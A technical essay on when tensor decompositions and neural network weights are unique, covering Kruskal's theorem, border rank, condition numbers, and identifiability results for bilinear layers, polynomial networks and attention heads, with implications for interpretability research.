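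De Silva and Lim prove that whenever every mode has length at least 2, the set of three-mode tensors without a best rank-2 approximation contains an open set, so a random tensor can be one of them with positive probability. Among real 2×2×2 tensors, no tensor of rank 3 has a best rank-2 approximation. For higher R, up to the length of the shortest mode, they construct tensors of rank R + 1 that have no best rank-R approximation. Changing the norm does not remove the problem.

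De Silva and Lim argue that a good fit is not enough when no best approximation exists, because it is then unclear what the approximate solution approximates, and the computed terms depend on where the optimiser stopped. I think this objection is decisive for anyone who wants to interpret the terms, but less so for someone who only wants to compress the tensor.

A best approximation always exists for a single term and for a Tucker decomposition with a core of fixed size. Capping the size of the terms also guarantees one, by the same compactness argument, but if the fitted terms reach the cap, they depend partly on where it was set.

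### Border rank

The border rank of a tensor is the smallest R for which tensors of rank at most R come arbitrarily close to it. The tensor A above has rank 3 and border rank 2. The gap between rank and border rank can be as large as we like, because each copy of A placed in its own block of a larger tensor adds one to the gap.

Tensors that meet Kruskal's condition have no gap. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz proved in 2026 that border rank equals rank for all of them, and even for decompositions that miss the inequality by one:

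k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 1

Their proof uses mixtures of slices, as several proofs of Kruskal's theorem do. Under the condition above, with m = R − k_C, a mixture has rank at most m only if all but m terms vanish from it. In a tensor with K slices, these mixtures therefore fill subspaces of dimension K − R + m. If the tensor had a border rank s smaller than R, its mixtures of rank at most m would fill at least K − s + m dimensions, because this dimension cannot fall when we pass to a limit. That exceeds K − R + m, so the border rank cannot be smaller than R.

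If a researcher's R terms pass Kruskal's test, no sequence of fits with fewer terms can approximate their sum with error tending to zero. The original tensor differs from that sum by the residual, and the theorem does not guarantee that the original tensor has a best rank-R approximation. *Guarantees for existence of a best canonical polyadic approximation* (2021) addresses when such an approximation exists for noisy low-rank tensors.

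### Kruskal's theorem with a margin for error

Linear independence is unreliable when the numbers are uncertain, because a tiny change can make dependent vectors independent. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) instead requires independence by a margin. For a chosen τ, a matrix's robust k-rank is the largest k such that every set of k columns has a smallest singular value of at least 1/τ. That singular value is zero exactly when the columns are dependent. Two unit vectors one degree apart have a smallest singular value of 0.012, so their ordinary k-rank is 2, but their robust k-rank is 2 only if τ is at least about 81.

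Suppose the robust k-ranks of a decomposition satisfy Kruskal's inequality. Take any other set of at most R terms, with vectors of bounded length, whose sum lies within ε of the first sum. After reordering and rescaling, each of its factor matrices then lies within ε′ of the original one, provided that

ε ≤ ε′ / (R⁶ · P_A · P_B · P_C)

Here P_A is a polynomial in three quantities for the first mode: τ, the bounds on the lengths of its vectors, and the length of the mode. P_B and P_C are defined the same way for the other two modes. The guaranteed error in the parts is therefore proportional to the error in the tensor, and proving this was the hard part. Kruskal's argument works by induction, and adapting it directly loses a factor of about τ times the mode length at every step, so the result would hold only for exponentially small errors. Bhaskara and colleagues found an induction that avoids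 this loss.

We can apply the theorem to trained weights without assuming that they contain a true low-rank core hidden under noise, which would be a strange assumption. We take one fit as the reference and apply the theorem to any other. If both lie within δ of the weights, they lie within 2δ of each other, so their parts must nearly agree if δ is small enough. Uniqueness therefore holds approximately, since all sufficiently good fits with R terms of bounded length have nearly the same parts. The bound on length excludes degenerate fits.

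The formula is useless as an error bar. For 100 terms, R⁶ alone is 10¹², so the theorem applies only when the error is far smaller than any low-rank fit to a trained network is likely to achieve. Checking a robust k-rank also requires examining every subset of columns, just as checking an ordinary k-rank does.

### How far a small error moves the parts

A condition number gives a sharper answer for one particular decomposition. It is the largest factor by which a very small change in the tensor can be magnified in the terms, considering only changes that leave a sum of R terms. To first order,

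change in the terms ≤ κ × change in the tensor

where the change in the terms is the square root of the sum of their squared changes. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *The condition number of join decompositions*, prove that κ is the reciprocal of the smallest singular value of a matrix U that anyone can write down from the decomposition. Scale the vectors of each term to length one. The term then contributes the column a⊗b⊗c, together with every tensor we get by replacing one of the three vectors with a member of an orthonormal basis of the directions perpendicular to it. That makes I + J + K − 2 columns per term for an I×J×K tensor.

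These columns are the directions in which the sum moves when one term changes slightly. If changes to different terms can nearly cancel, the terms can change a lot while the sum barely changes, and κ is large. κ is at its minimum, 1, if the vectors of every pair of terms are orthogonal in all three modes.

For every finite n, the two-term tensor Aₙ has k-ranks 2, 2 and 2, which add up to the 6 that Kruskal requires, so its decomposition is unique. With a and b orthonormal, the formula gives κ ≈ 2.8n³, or about 2,900 at n = 10 and 2.8 million at n = 100. A provably unique decomposition can therefore be useless when the tensor is known to only three digits.

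Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven prove that κ always grows without limit as a CP fit degenerates, so it can be used to detect degeneration. They do not know whether the same holds for block term decompositions, although κ is defined for those too. κ is also infinite whenever a continuous family of decompositions gives the same tensor. But it measures only what happens close to the decomposition at hand, so ruling out a different one far away still takes a uniqueness theorem.

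The choice of algorithm can make the error larger than κ implies. The Jennrich–Harshman method combines all the slices into two, which form a tensor with its own condition number. *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable* (Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2018) shows that this condition number can be far larger than κ. For every tensor shape whose modes are all longer than R + 1, every algorithm of this type is unstable on some open set of rank-R tensors. The result can be inaccurate even when each step is numerically stable, because reducing the tensor to two slices discards the information that distinguishes similar terms.

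Their analysis of random tensors shows why two slices are the worst case. Each term has only two numbers along the third mode, so the c's are directions in a plane, and among many random directions in a plane, some nearly coincide. For large R, there is at least about a 5% chance that κ exceeds 4R², which is 40,000 for 100 terms. With K slices, the corresponding lower bound grows only as R to the power 2/(K − 1), which is very slow for twelve slices.

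Their experiments with random decompositions typically lost a few digits of precision. That is tolerable when the only errors are rounding errors near the sixteenth digit. If the tensor is low-rank only to within 1%, magnifying the error by the same factor can ruin the answer, so it seems wise to use a two-slice solution as a starting point and then refit the terms to all the slices.

### Choosing the number of terms

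Every result above takes R as given. Johan Håstad proved in 1990 that computing tensor rank is NP-hard, and Bhaskara and colleagues note that several low-rank approximation problems are NP-hard as well. They give an algorithm that finds a fit with R terms and at most five times the promised error, but it still needs R as an input, and its running time grows exponentially with R².

The exact rank of trained weights would be of little use even if we could compute it. If we add a little random noise to a 24×24×24 tensor of rank 5, the result almost surely has rank 198 or more, because sums of fewer terms have too few parameters to fill the space. It is more useful to know how many terms a fit needs to come within a given distance δ of the tensor. We can easily compute a lower bound on this number by merging two modes to turn the tensor into a matrix and counting the singular values larger than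 δ. This bound cannot exceed the length of the unmerged mode, so we learn little from it about tensors with more terms than dimensions.

Lovitz and Petrov give a bound that can go further. If a tensor is a sum of N rank-one terms, its rank is at least the smaller of N and k_A + k_B + k_C − N − 1. For example, a 10×10×10 tensor that is a sum of sixteen such terms, with all k-ranks equal to 10, has rank at least thirteen.

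A fit with too few terms has to merge or drop parts, and adding a term later may change all the others. The best rank-one approximation need not appear in the best rank-two approximation, so we cannot find the terms one at a time as we can with an SVD.

Too many terms destroy uniqueness outright. If two terms already fit exactly and we ask for three, we can split one of them:

a⊗b⊗c = a⊗b⊗c′ + a⊗b⊗(c − c′)

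This holds for every vector c′, so there are infinitely many fits, and κ is infinite. In a noisy tensor, the surplus term will partly fit the noise, which may single out one split, but only because of the noise.

Symmetric tensors are less fragile, because every term has the form v⊗v⊗v and cannot be split this way. Lovitz and Petrov give conditions under which a symmetric tensor has no other symmetric decomposition, even when we allow one or more extra terms. For general tensors, chemists rely on practical checks, such as core consistency and fitting the two halves of the data separately.

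### What a study could report about its own tensor

The obvious first check on an approximation is the size of the residual as a fraction of the tensor's norm, but this treats all entries alike, and a network may depend heavily on a few small ones. Putting the fitted weights back into the model and measuring the loss would show whether the discarded part matters.

Two quantities that can help detect degeneracy are easy to report: the norm of each term relative to that of the whole tensor, and the cosine between each pair of terms, which is the product of the cosines between their a's, b's and c's. Two terms may be degenerate if both are much larger than the tensor and their cosine is near −1. If both keep growing when the optimiser runs for longer, their vectors should not be interpreted.

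When R is no larger than the size of any mode, the smallest singular value of each factor matrix is also worth giving. No subset of a matrix's columns can have a smaller singular value than this, so three routine calculations establish the robust k-ranks without a search through subsets.

The condition number is most informative when read alongside the sizes of the terms. Suppose a tensor has norm 1, a fit has a residual of 0.05, and κ is 3. Another equally good fit can differ from this one by up to 0.1, so to first order its terms can differ by up to 0.3. A term of norm 0.8 would still be recognisable, but a term of norm 0.2 could be completely different, so a study should not name it. The matrix U has as many rows as the tensor has entries, but inner products between its columns factor mode by mode, so it is enough to work with a square matrix with R(I + J + K − 2) rows. For twenty terms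 in a stack of twelve 768×768 matrices, that is 30,920 rows, which is large but manageable.

No theorem gives the value of R, so a study could report the lower bound from the singular values and repeat the fit for several larger values of R. A term whose vectors stay the same across these fits is a better candidate for a mechanism than one that appears at only one value of R.

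## Theorems on bilinear and polynomial layers

The theorems so far start from a tensor, but a network's behaviour depends on the function that a layer computes, and different weight tensors can give the same function. For a bilinear layer f(x) = D((Lx)⊙(Rx)), the weights directly give the tensor T = Σ dₕ⊗lₕ⊗rₕ. The parts of T may belong to the computation or only reflect the particular weights that training produced, depending on how much of T the function determines.

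### What the function determines

Output i of the layer is Σ Tᵢⱼₖ xⱼxₖ, summed over j and k. We can split T into a symmetric part, the average of Tᵢⱼₖ and Tᵢₖⱼ, and an antisymmetric part, half their difference. Swapping j and k reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part but leaves xⱼxₖ unchanged, so the antisymmetric terms sum to zero for every x. The function therefore depends only on the symmetric part of T. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument as a first step towards a measure of similarity between networks.

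No further information is lost. Let S(x, y) be the symmetrised tensor applied to two inputs. Then

2S(x, y) = f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)

and inserting basis vectors for x and y gives every entry of the symmetrised tensor. This is the polarisation identity, and it means that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. Because f is a polynomial, its values on any small ball of inputs are enough. If the inputs fill only a subspace, they determine the tensor only on that subspace.

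Kruskal's condition on the factors D, L and R is thus a condition on the stored weights. A layer can pass it while its function leaves the hidden units wide open. Take

f(x) = (x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂)

One layer computes this with the units (x₁+x₂)(x₁−x₂) and (2x₁)(x₂), one for each output. D, L and R then all have k-rank 2, which gives the total of 6 that Kruskal requires, so T has only one decomposition into two terms. But the same function also equals

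(4, 3)/25 · 2(2x₁−x₂)(x₁+2x₂) + (−3, 4)/25 · (3x₁+x₂)(3x₂−x₁)

which is a layer with two entirely different units. Rotating the two output vectors by any other angle gives yet another such layer. Two units have eight free parameters between them here, while f has only six coefficients, so some freedom was inevitable. Wider layers have proportionally more coefficients, and we need a theorem that works on the symmetrised tensor to find out whether they have enough.

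### Each hidden unit as a difference of two squares

The obvious attempt is to write the symmetrised tensor as a sum of rank-one terms and apply Kruskal's theorem to those. Every hidden unit is a difference of two squares:

(l·x)(r·x) = ¼((l+r)·x)² − ¼((l−r)·x)²

A layer with R units therefore becomes a sum of 2R rank-one terms, dₕ⊗(lₕ+rₕ)⊗(lₕ+rₕ) and dₕ⊗(lₕ−rₕ)⊗(lₕ−rₕ), with coefficients ¼ and −¼. Each output vector dₕ occurs twice, so the k-rank in the output mode is 1. Even if the other two k-ranks reach their maximum of 2R, the total is 4R + 1, but Kruskal's theorem requires 4R + 2 for 2R terms, so the condition fails for bilinear layers of any width.

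The rank-one terms are ambiguous. If we multiply l by a number α and divide r by it, the product (l·x)(r·x) stays the same, but l+r and l−r change direction, so each α gives a different pair of squares for the same unit. All the real ways of writing the product as a difference of two squares arise like this, up to signs and swapping l with r, so we lose nothing by keeping the two squares together.

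### Separating the units as blocks

The two squares together form the block dₕ⊗Qₕ, where Qₕ = ½(lₕrₕᵀ + rₕlₕᵀ) is a symmetric matrix of rank 2 unless lₕ and rₕ are proportional. Block term theorems apply to sums of such blocks. In De Lathauwer's basic version, the blocks are unique if no two output vectors are proportional and the 2R vectors l₁, r₁, …, l_R, r_R are linearly independent.

An eigenvalue calculation then gives the units. For example, suppose a layer has the outputs x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄, with interaction matrices S and S′. Then S′S⁻¹ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 2, 2. Each eigenvalue occurs twice because each unit has two vectors. The eigenspaces are the plane of the first two inputs and the plane of the last two, and restricting S to each plane gives the products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄.

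It remains to split each Qₕ into lₕ and rₕ. Polynomials factor in only one way, so (l·x)(r·x) determines l and r up to swapping them and scaling one against the other. To find the factors, let λ be the positive eigenvalue of Q with unit eigenvector v, and −μ the negative one with unit eigenvector w. Then

(l·x)(r·x) = ((√λ v + √μ w)·x) ((√λ v − √μ w)·x)

The eigenvectors v and w are orthogonal and generally differ from l and r. When l and r have the same length, v and w point along l+r and l−r. The eigenvectors of a single unit's interaction matrix therefore generally give different directions to interpret than the unit's own factors do, though both descriptions are exact.

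Units with proportional output vectors cannot be separated in this way. For every number t,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + t x₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − t x₂)

so two units that write to the same direction have infinitely many alternatives. The same is true of a layer with a single output, or of the interaction matrix for one chosen direction. Identifying the units requires comparing at least two output directions.

With 512 inputs, De Lathauwer's basic condition covers at most 256 units, because each unit needs two vectors and all of them must be independent. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018) give a Kruskal-type condition for blocks that covers more units. It uses the k′-rank, the largest number k′ such that the vectors in any k′ blocks are independent. If the output vectors are independent, R blocks are unique when R plus the k′-ranks of the left and right factors is at least 2R + 2. Both k′-ranks are at most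 256 here, so the limit is 510 units. Their newer generic theorem would reach 512, the number of outputs, but it concerns blocks with unrelated left and right factors. Symmetric blocks have measure zero among those, so a theorem about almost all blocks need not hold for them.

### Layers with power activations

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, developed the theory of identifiability for networks whose hidden units raise a linear function to a fixed power. A layer with n₀ inputs, n₁ hidden units and n₂ outputs computes W₂(W₁x)ᵖ, with the power p taken entry by entry. For p = 2 these are squared units, which are bilinear units with l = r. The function stays the same if we reorder the hidden units, or multiply a unit's input weights by a nonzero α and divide its output weights by αᵖ. An architecture is globally identifiable if the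 function of a generic network determines the weights up to these changes, and finitely identifiable if it leaves finitely many other alternatives.

A unit with input vector a and output vector w contributes a rank-one term with p + 1 modes, w⊗a⊗…⊗a. That lets Usevich and colleagues use Kruskal's condition for several modes. Writing k₁ for the k-rank of the hidden units' input vectors and k₂ for that of their output vectors, we need k₂ + p·k₁ ≥ 2n₁ + p, or

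p ≥ (2n₁ − k₂) / (k₁ − 1)

This guarantees uniqueness for one given layer, provided that no two input vectors are proportional and no output vector is zero. For generic weights each k-rank equals the smaller dimension of its matrix, which gives the two-layer condition

p ≥ (2n₁ − min(n₂, n₁)) / (min(n₁, n₀) − 1)

An architecture that satisfies this condition is globally identifiable, and polynomial-time tensor algorithms can recover its weights from the function. With one output, the condition requires an activation of degree at least three. Squares are not enough because x₁² + x₂² also equals ½(x₁+x₂)² + ½(x₁−x₂)².

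These results compare layers with the same number of hidden units. Usevich and colleagues prove that adding one neuron to any hidden layer of any such network destroys uniqueness, because infinitely many settings of the enlarged network's weights compute the old function. The new neuron can have zero output weights and arbitrary input weights, or it can take over any share of an existing neuron's output, like a surplus term in a tensor fit. Both constructions also work for bilinear units.

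It follows that in a unique network, no two neurons in a hidden layer have proportional input weights, and every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero output weight. These conditions are also sufficient for uniqueness in a two-layer network with p ≥ 2n₁ − 1. More generally, the hidden neurons' outputs must be linearly independent as functions, because otherwise one neuron could be removed and the output weights of the others adjusted to compensate.

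Trained layers often contain dead or duplicated neurons, so a researcher should remove these before asking whether the remaining units are unique. Even then, uniqueness means only that no other layer of the same size computes the same function. Larger layers can always compute it too, so preferring the smallest layer is an added rule, though a mild one. A deeper network may not have a single smallest version. Usevich and colleagues suggest that a network with widths 2, 4, 4, 2 might shrink either to 2, 3, 4, 2 or to 2, 4, 3, 2, each with its own unique weights.

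### The numbers at width 512

With squared units and 512 inputs and outputs, the two-layer condition becomes 2 ≥ (2n₁ − 512)/511, which holds for up to 767 hidden units. Adding biases doesn't change this limit. Transformers commonly have four times as many hidden units as their width, which here would be 2,048. The right-hand side would then be 3,584/511, slightly more than 7, so the units would need a degree of at least 8.

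At the other extreme, a layer can have too many units to be identifiable. Squares of linear functions in 512 variables lie in a space of dimension 512·513/2 = 131,328. If a layer has more units than that, some combination Σ cₕ(aₕ·x)² of its squares is zero, with coefficients cₕ that are not all zero. We can then add cₕv to each output vector wₕ, for any vector v, without changing the function.

Between 767 and 131,328 units, the two-layer condition can't determine whether a layer's decomposition is unique, and failing it is not evidence that other decompositions exist. Sharper theorems settle nearly the whole range. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2014) covers tensors with symmetric slices, which is exactly the case of squared units, and its bounds raise the limit from 767 to 991.

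Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, prove a limit close to the best possible. A squared unit has 512 + 512 − 1 = 1,023 free parameters, and small changes to the unit move its tensor within a 1,023-dimensional space called its tangent space. When random units are added one at a time, each new unit's tangent space at first has no overlap with the space spanned by the earlier ones. Once the overlap begins, it must grow with every further unit until the tangent spaces together span the whole space. If it stopped growing before then, there would be a non-trivial subspace that stays the same under every change of basis, and no such subspace exists. The overlap cannot exceed 1,023 dimensions, so going from no overlap to filling the whole space takes at most 1,023 units.

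The function has 512 × 131,328 = 67,239,936 coefficients, enough for 65,728 units with 1,023 parameters each. The decomposition is generically unique for up to 64,704 squared units, which is 65,728 minus the length of the transition and one more unit for the step from dimension counts to uniqueness. With 65,729 or more units, the parameters outnumber the coefficients and there are infinitely many alternative decompositions. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (Yang, 2013) uses the same kind of count to show when a tensor has infinitely many block term decompositions.

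A result about generic squared units does not carry over to bilinear ones, because a bilinear layer written as squares has every output vector twice, and such layers have measure zero among layers of squares. But the general theorem of Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti applies directly to bilinear units, although they don't discuss this case. Its one side condition is that a unit's tangent space determines the unit up to finitely many choices, which holds when there are at least two outputs. A unit dₕ⊗Qₕ has 3 × 512 − 2 = 1,534 free parameters, so the same arithmetic gives uniqueness for up to 42,298 bilinear units and infinitely many alternative decompositions for 43,834 or more.

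| What has to be unique, with 512 inputs and outputs | Theorem | Covers up to | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored tensor of a bilinear layer | Kruskal | 767 units | checkable in principle |
| Stored tensor of a bilinear layer | generic bound reported by Borsoi and colleagues | 87,494 | almost all weights |
| Units of a bilinear layer, from its function | independent blocks | 256 | checkable by rank calculations |
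| Units of a bilinear layer, from its function | k′-rank of blocks | 510 | checkable in principle |
| Units of a bilinear layer, from its function | Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti | 42,298 | almost all weights |
| Squared units, from the function | Usevich and colleagues | 767 | almost all weights |
| Squared units, from the function | Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti | 64,704 | almost all weights |

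With 60,000 hidden units, the stored tensor generically has only one decomposition, but infinitely many layers of the same size compute the same function. Practical layers are much smaller. At 2,048 units, almost every choice of weights gives a function that determines all of its bilinear units up to order, swapping and scale, so the prospects for interpretability are much better than the limit of 767 suggests.

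The result still holds for almost all weights rather than all of them, so a trained layer may be an exception. A k′-rank is as impractical to check as an ordinary k-rank, so the direct certificate stops at 256 units. A weaker check goes further. If the matrix of derivatives of the symmetrised tensor with respect to the weights has the largest possible rank, no continuous family of alternatives passes through the trained weights. For 2,048 units at width 512, the calculation uses a square matrix with about 3.1 million rows, which is hardly practical. For 256 units at width 64, the matrix has 48,640 rows, which a large machine could handle. The check cannot rule out isolated alternatives elsewhere.

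### Deeper networks

A network that alternates several weight matrices with power activations has infinitely many alternatives if two of its consecutive layers do. Usevich and colleagues prove a converse, which they call the localisation theorem. For each hidden layer, they form a two-layer network from the weights into and out of that layer, and set its number of inputs to the smallest width of any earlier layer, including the input layer. If all these two-layer networks are finitely identifiable, so is the whole network.

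The number of inputs is reduced to account for bottlenecks, because a layer that comes after a narrow one receives only what passed through the narrow layer, however wide the layers in between. The proof works by induction on the layers and shows at each step that the matrix of derivatives has full rank. It is enough to find one choice of weights for which the rank is full, since it is then full for almost all choices. This argument excludes continuous families of alternatives but does not determine how many isolated alternatives there are, so it proves finite identifiability and not global identifiability.

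Networks with squared activations always satisfy the two-layer condition if their widths never increase and are all at least 2. A single output is also allowed if the last activation has degree 3 or more. This result settled a conjecture from earlier work. After a bottleneck of width b, the condition allows hidden layers of up to p(b − 1) units, where p is the activation degree. For squared activations and b = 64, the limit is 126 units. Usevich and colleagues note that the 2014 theorems of Domanov and De Lathauwer raise this limit to b(b − 1)/2, or 2,016 units.

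Together, the localisation theorem and the sharper bounds also cover networks that widen. For a network with squared units and widths (512, 2,048, 2,048, 512), the two-layer networks to check have widths (512, 2,048, 2,048) and (512, 2,048, 512). The first is generically unique by a theorem of Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) for layers with at least as many outputs as hidden units, and the second is generically unique by the bound of 64,704. The full network is therefore finitely identifiable.

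A stack of MLPs in a transformer is not a network of this kind, so none of the theorems here covers it. Each MLP passes its output to the next through a vector of 512 entries, so the 2,048×2,048 matrix between their hidden layers has rank at most 512, while generic matrices of that size have full rank. Skip connections also add each layer's input to its output, and attention layers come between the MLPs.

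Usevich and colleagues show that a network is finitely identifiable if all widths before the output are at least 2 and each hidden layer has degree at least 2n − 1, where n is that layer's width. The best earlier bound grew with the square of the width. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) strengthens the conclusion to global identifiability for the same degrees, provided there are at least two outputs. A layer of width 512 would need degree at least 1,023, so for interpretability the result matters mainly as support for a conjecture by Usevich and colleagues that global identifiability holds wherever the localisation theorem applies.

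The conjecture concerns generic weights, and it has to, because particular weights can break it. Usevich and colleagues give a network with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of two squared units each, which computes

((x₁² + x₂²)², (x₁² − x₂²)²)

Two different sets of weights compute the same outputs, (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². The first set squares x₁ and x₂, then squares the sum and difference of the results. The second squares x₁+x₂ and x₁−x₂, combines the results into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, and squares both. It then obtains the second output by subtraction, as (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)². In both networks every pair of consecutive layers is unique, because the weight matrices are invertible. A researcher who certified the layers two at a time would therefore accept both accounts of the computation, even though their first layers square different quantities.

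The same can happen with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes networks with three hidden layers in which the first two layers together are identifiable, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not. In these networks, the output of the first two layers stays within a bounded region where every neuron of the third layer is active. The third layer then acts as a linear map, so an invertible matrix X can be inserted after it and cancelled in the next layer, just as between the factors of an ordinary matrix. If the third layer received unrestricted inputs, its nonlinearity would determine its weights.

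## Theorems on attention heads

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of the same vector, while an attention head multiplies linear functions of different tokens' vectors. The head's score for tokens i and j is xᵢᵀAxⱼ, where A is the QK matrix W_Qᵀ W_K. Most models then apply a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one over j. The head's output at token i is the sum of the vectors Vxⱼ weighted by the results, where V is the OV matrix W_O W_V. We can ask whether the head's function determines A and V, and whether A and V determine any finer structure inside the head.

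### The free choice of basis inside a head

The second question has the simpler answer. A stays the same under the change of basis described earlier, with any invertible matrix C:

W_K → C W_K and W_Q → C⁻ᵀ W_Q

In the same way, replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves V unchanged for any invertible N. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) prove in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that there is no other freedom if the rank of A equals the head size. Any two ways of factoring A into queries and keys are then related by exactly one matrix C.

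A researcher may find that coordinate 17 of a head's keys is large on plural nouns, but a model that computes the same function with a different C may have no such coordinate. Changing C doesn't change the span of the rows of W_K, so it makes sense to say that the head reads its keys from a particular 64-dimensional subspace.

In *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) prove that in a layer without normalisation, a change of basis can turn the combined query matrix of all heads into the identity, if that matrix is invertible and the neighbouring weights absorb the change. They then trained GPT-style models without query weights, using the identity in place of every query matrix. After they adjusted the scale of the attention scores, a model with 117 million parameters matched the validation loss of a standard one with 124 million, which suggests that the standard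 model's query weights were redundant.

### One head

Henry and colleagues first study attention without softmax, where token i receives

Σⱼ (xᵢᵀAxⱼ) Vxⱼ

This function is a polynomial of degree three in the token vectors. Multiplying A by a nonzero number and dividing V by the same number does not change the function. With at least two tokens, the function provably determines A and V up to this rescaling, unless the function is zero or both matrices have rank one.

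The argument uses the unique factorisation of polynomials. In the output at token 1, the terms that contain x₁ once and x₂ twice are (x₁ᵀAx₂)Vx₂. If V has rank at least two, the entries of Vx₂ have no common factor, so x₁ᵀAx₂ is the largest factor that all outputs share, and this gives A up to scale. If V has rank one but A does not, x₁ᵀAx₂ cannot be factored further, and we can recognise it as the factor that contains x₁. If A = q⊗k and V = h⊗v, however, token i receives

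(q·xᵢ) Σⱼ (k·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) h

and exchanging k with v gives the same function. Say that k responds to negation and v to sentiment. On one account the head attends to negated tokens and copies their sentiment, and on the other it attends to tokens with sentiment and copies whether they are negated. Heads in real models have room for a much higher rank, so the exception will seldom apply to a whole head. It matters more to a researcher who splits A and V into rank-one pieces, because k and v are interchangeable in every term that results.

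With softmax, even the scale is determined. Henry and colleagues prove that the function computed by a single softmax head with nonzero V determines both A and V, whatever their ranks. If every token in the input is the same vector x, all attention weights are equal and the output is Vx, which gives V. If the input has two tokens, x and y, the output at x lies on the line between Vx and Vy, and its position gives the attention weight on y. The logarithm of the ratio of the weight on y to the weight on x is xᵀA(y − x), and its values for all x and y determine A.

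### Several heads without softmax

Two heads without softmax contribute the sum A₁⊗V₁ + A₂⊗V₂, and for every number c

A₁⊗V₁ + A₂⊗V₂ = (A₁ + cA₂)⊗V₁ + A₂⊗(V₂ − cV₁)

On the right, one head attends by a mixture of the two original criteria, and the other compensates by writing something different. More generally, any invertible H×H matrix can mix H heads in this way. This is the same ambiguity as in ordinary matrix factorization, with each A and each V treated as one long vector.

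The size of the heads usually prevents such mixing. A head of size 64 has a QK matrix of rank at most 64. In a layer with twelve such heads and token vectors of length 768, the 768 rows of the twelve query matrices are generically linearly independent, as are the 768 rows of the key matrices. A mixture of s of the QK matrices then has rank 64s. Mixing even two would require a head of size 128, so the only mixtures that fit in heads of size 64 are reordered and rescaled versions of the original heads.

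Heads that share their keys and values are an exception, and many recent models have them. With a common W_K,

A₁ + cA₂ = (W_Q₁ + cW_Q₂)ᵀ W_K

which has rank at most 64 for every c. With a common W_V, the matrix V₂ − cV₁ stays within the limit too. So without softmax, heads that share both could mix freely, and nothing in the function would distinguish them.

This rank argument only compares mixtures of the original matrices. The function also determines slightly less than the sum A₁⊗V₁ + A₂⊗V₂, because xⱼ enters both the score and the value, and the output depends only on the average over these two roles. The general theorem of Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti, which gave the limit for bilinear units, seems to prove uniqueness despite these limitations for heads with separate weights. A head of size 64 has 188,415 free parameters, and the function has about 174 billion coefficients, so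 the arithmetic used for bilinear layers gives uniqueness for almost all weights up to about 736,000 heads. *On the Identifiability of Transformer Self-Attention* (Henry, 2026), a conference talk, described work on multi-head attention with and without softmax, so a direct treatment may follow.

### Several heads with softmax

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved the central theorem on standard multi-head attention in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*. If no two heads in a layer have the same QK matrix, the heads are linearly independent as functions, meaning that their outputs can sum to zero on all inputs only if every OV matrix is zero. Now suppose two layers compute the same function, and each has distinct QK matrices, with all QK and OV matrices of the full rank their head size allows. Then the two layers have the same QK and OV matrices, apart from the order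 of the heads, and their query, key, value and output matrices can differ only by the matrices C and N described above.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, found a way to see the separate heads in the layer's output. Feed the layer one token q + u followed by m copies of q, and read the output at the last token. In head h, the odd token's score exceeds the others by qᵀAₕu. With rₕ = exp(qᵀAₕu), its attention weight is rₕ/(m + rₕ), so its presence changes the layer's output by

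Σₕ rₕ/(m + rₕ) · Vₕu

As a function of m, this sum has a pole at −rₕ for each head, and a rational function splits into such fractions in only one way. A mixed matrix A₁ + cA₂ would move the pole, so heads can't be mixed as they can in attention without softmax. For H heads, 2H values of m are enough to find all the poles. Kim and Kim repeat this for many choices of q and u, match up the heads, and recover all of them exactly. Their method needs about 28 million queries for twelve heads and token vectors of length 768. If two layers agree on all inputs of three tokens, they agree on all inputs.

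The theorem requires the heads to have distinct QK matrices. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives examples of multi-head layers in which different weights compute the same function because the heads attend identically. Kim and Kim explain that the output then depends only on the sum of those heads' OV matrices. Two heads of size 64 with the same A act as one head whose OV matrix can have rank 128, and there are many ways to divide that matrix between them. A researcher who finds two heads with matching attention patterns should therefore interpret their joint output first.

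Two heads are unlikely to coincide exactly after training, but they can be close. Kim and Kim show with a two-head example that no single bound on the ratio of error in the recovered weights to error in the outputs holds for all pairs of distinct heads. This resembles a degenerate tensor fit. If one head has QK matrix A + B/n and OV matrix nV, and the other has A and −nV, then the OV matrices grow without limit as n grows, but the sum of the two heads converges to the rate at which the output of a head with matrices A and V changes as A moves in the direction B. For large n, the two heads' outputs are large and mostly cancel, so examining either head alone reveals little about what the pair computes.

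### Stacks of attention layers

When one attention layer feeds the next directly, a new freedom appears between them. Any invertible matrix G can transform the first layer's output, and the second layer can undo it:

V₁ → GV₁, A₂ → G⁻ᵀA₂G⁻¹, V₂ → V₂G⁻¹

For networks with one head per layer and no softmax, Henry and colleagues rewrite the weights in terms of the original input. The second layer's scores become xᵢᵀM₂xⱼ with M₂ = V₁ᵀA₂V₁, and every later layer has a matrix of the same kind. They also define L as the product of all the V's. Their main theorem applies to inputs of at least three tokens. If every M has rank at least two, and no M after the first is antisymmetric, the function the network computes determines all the M's and L up to scale factors that cancel.

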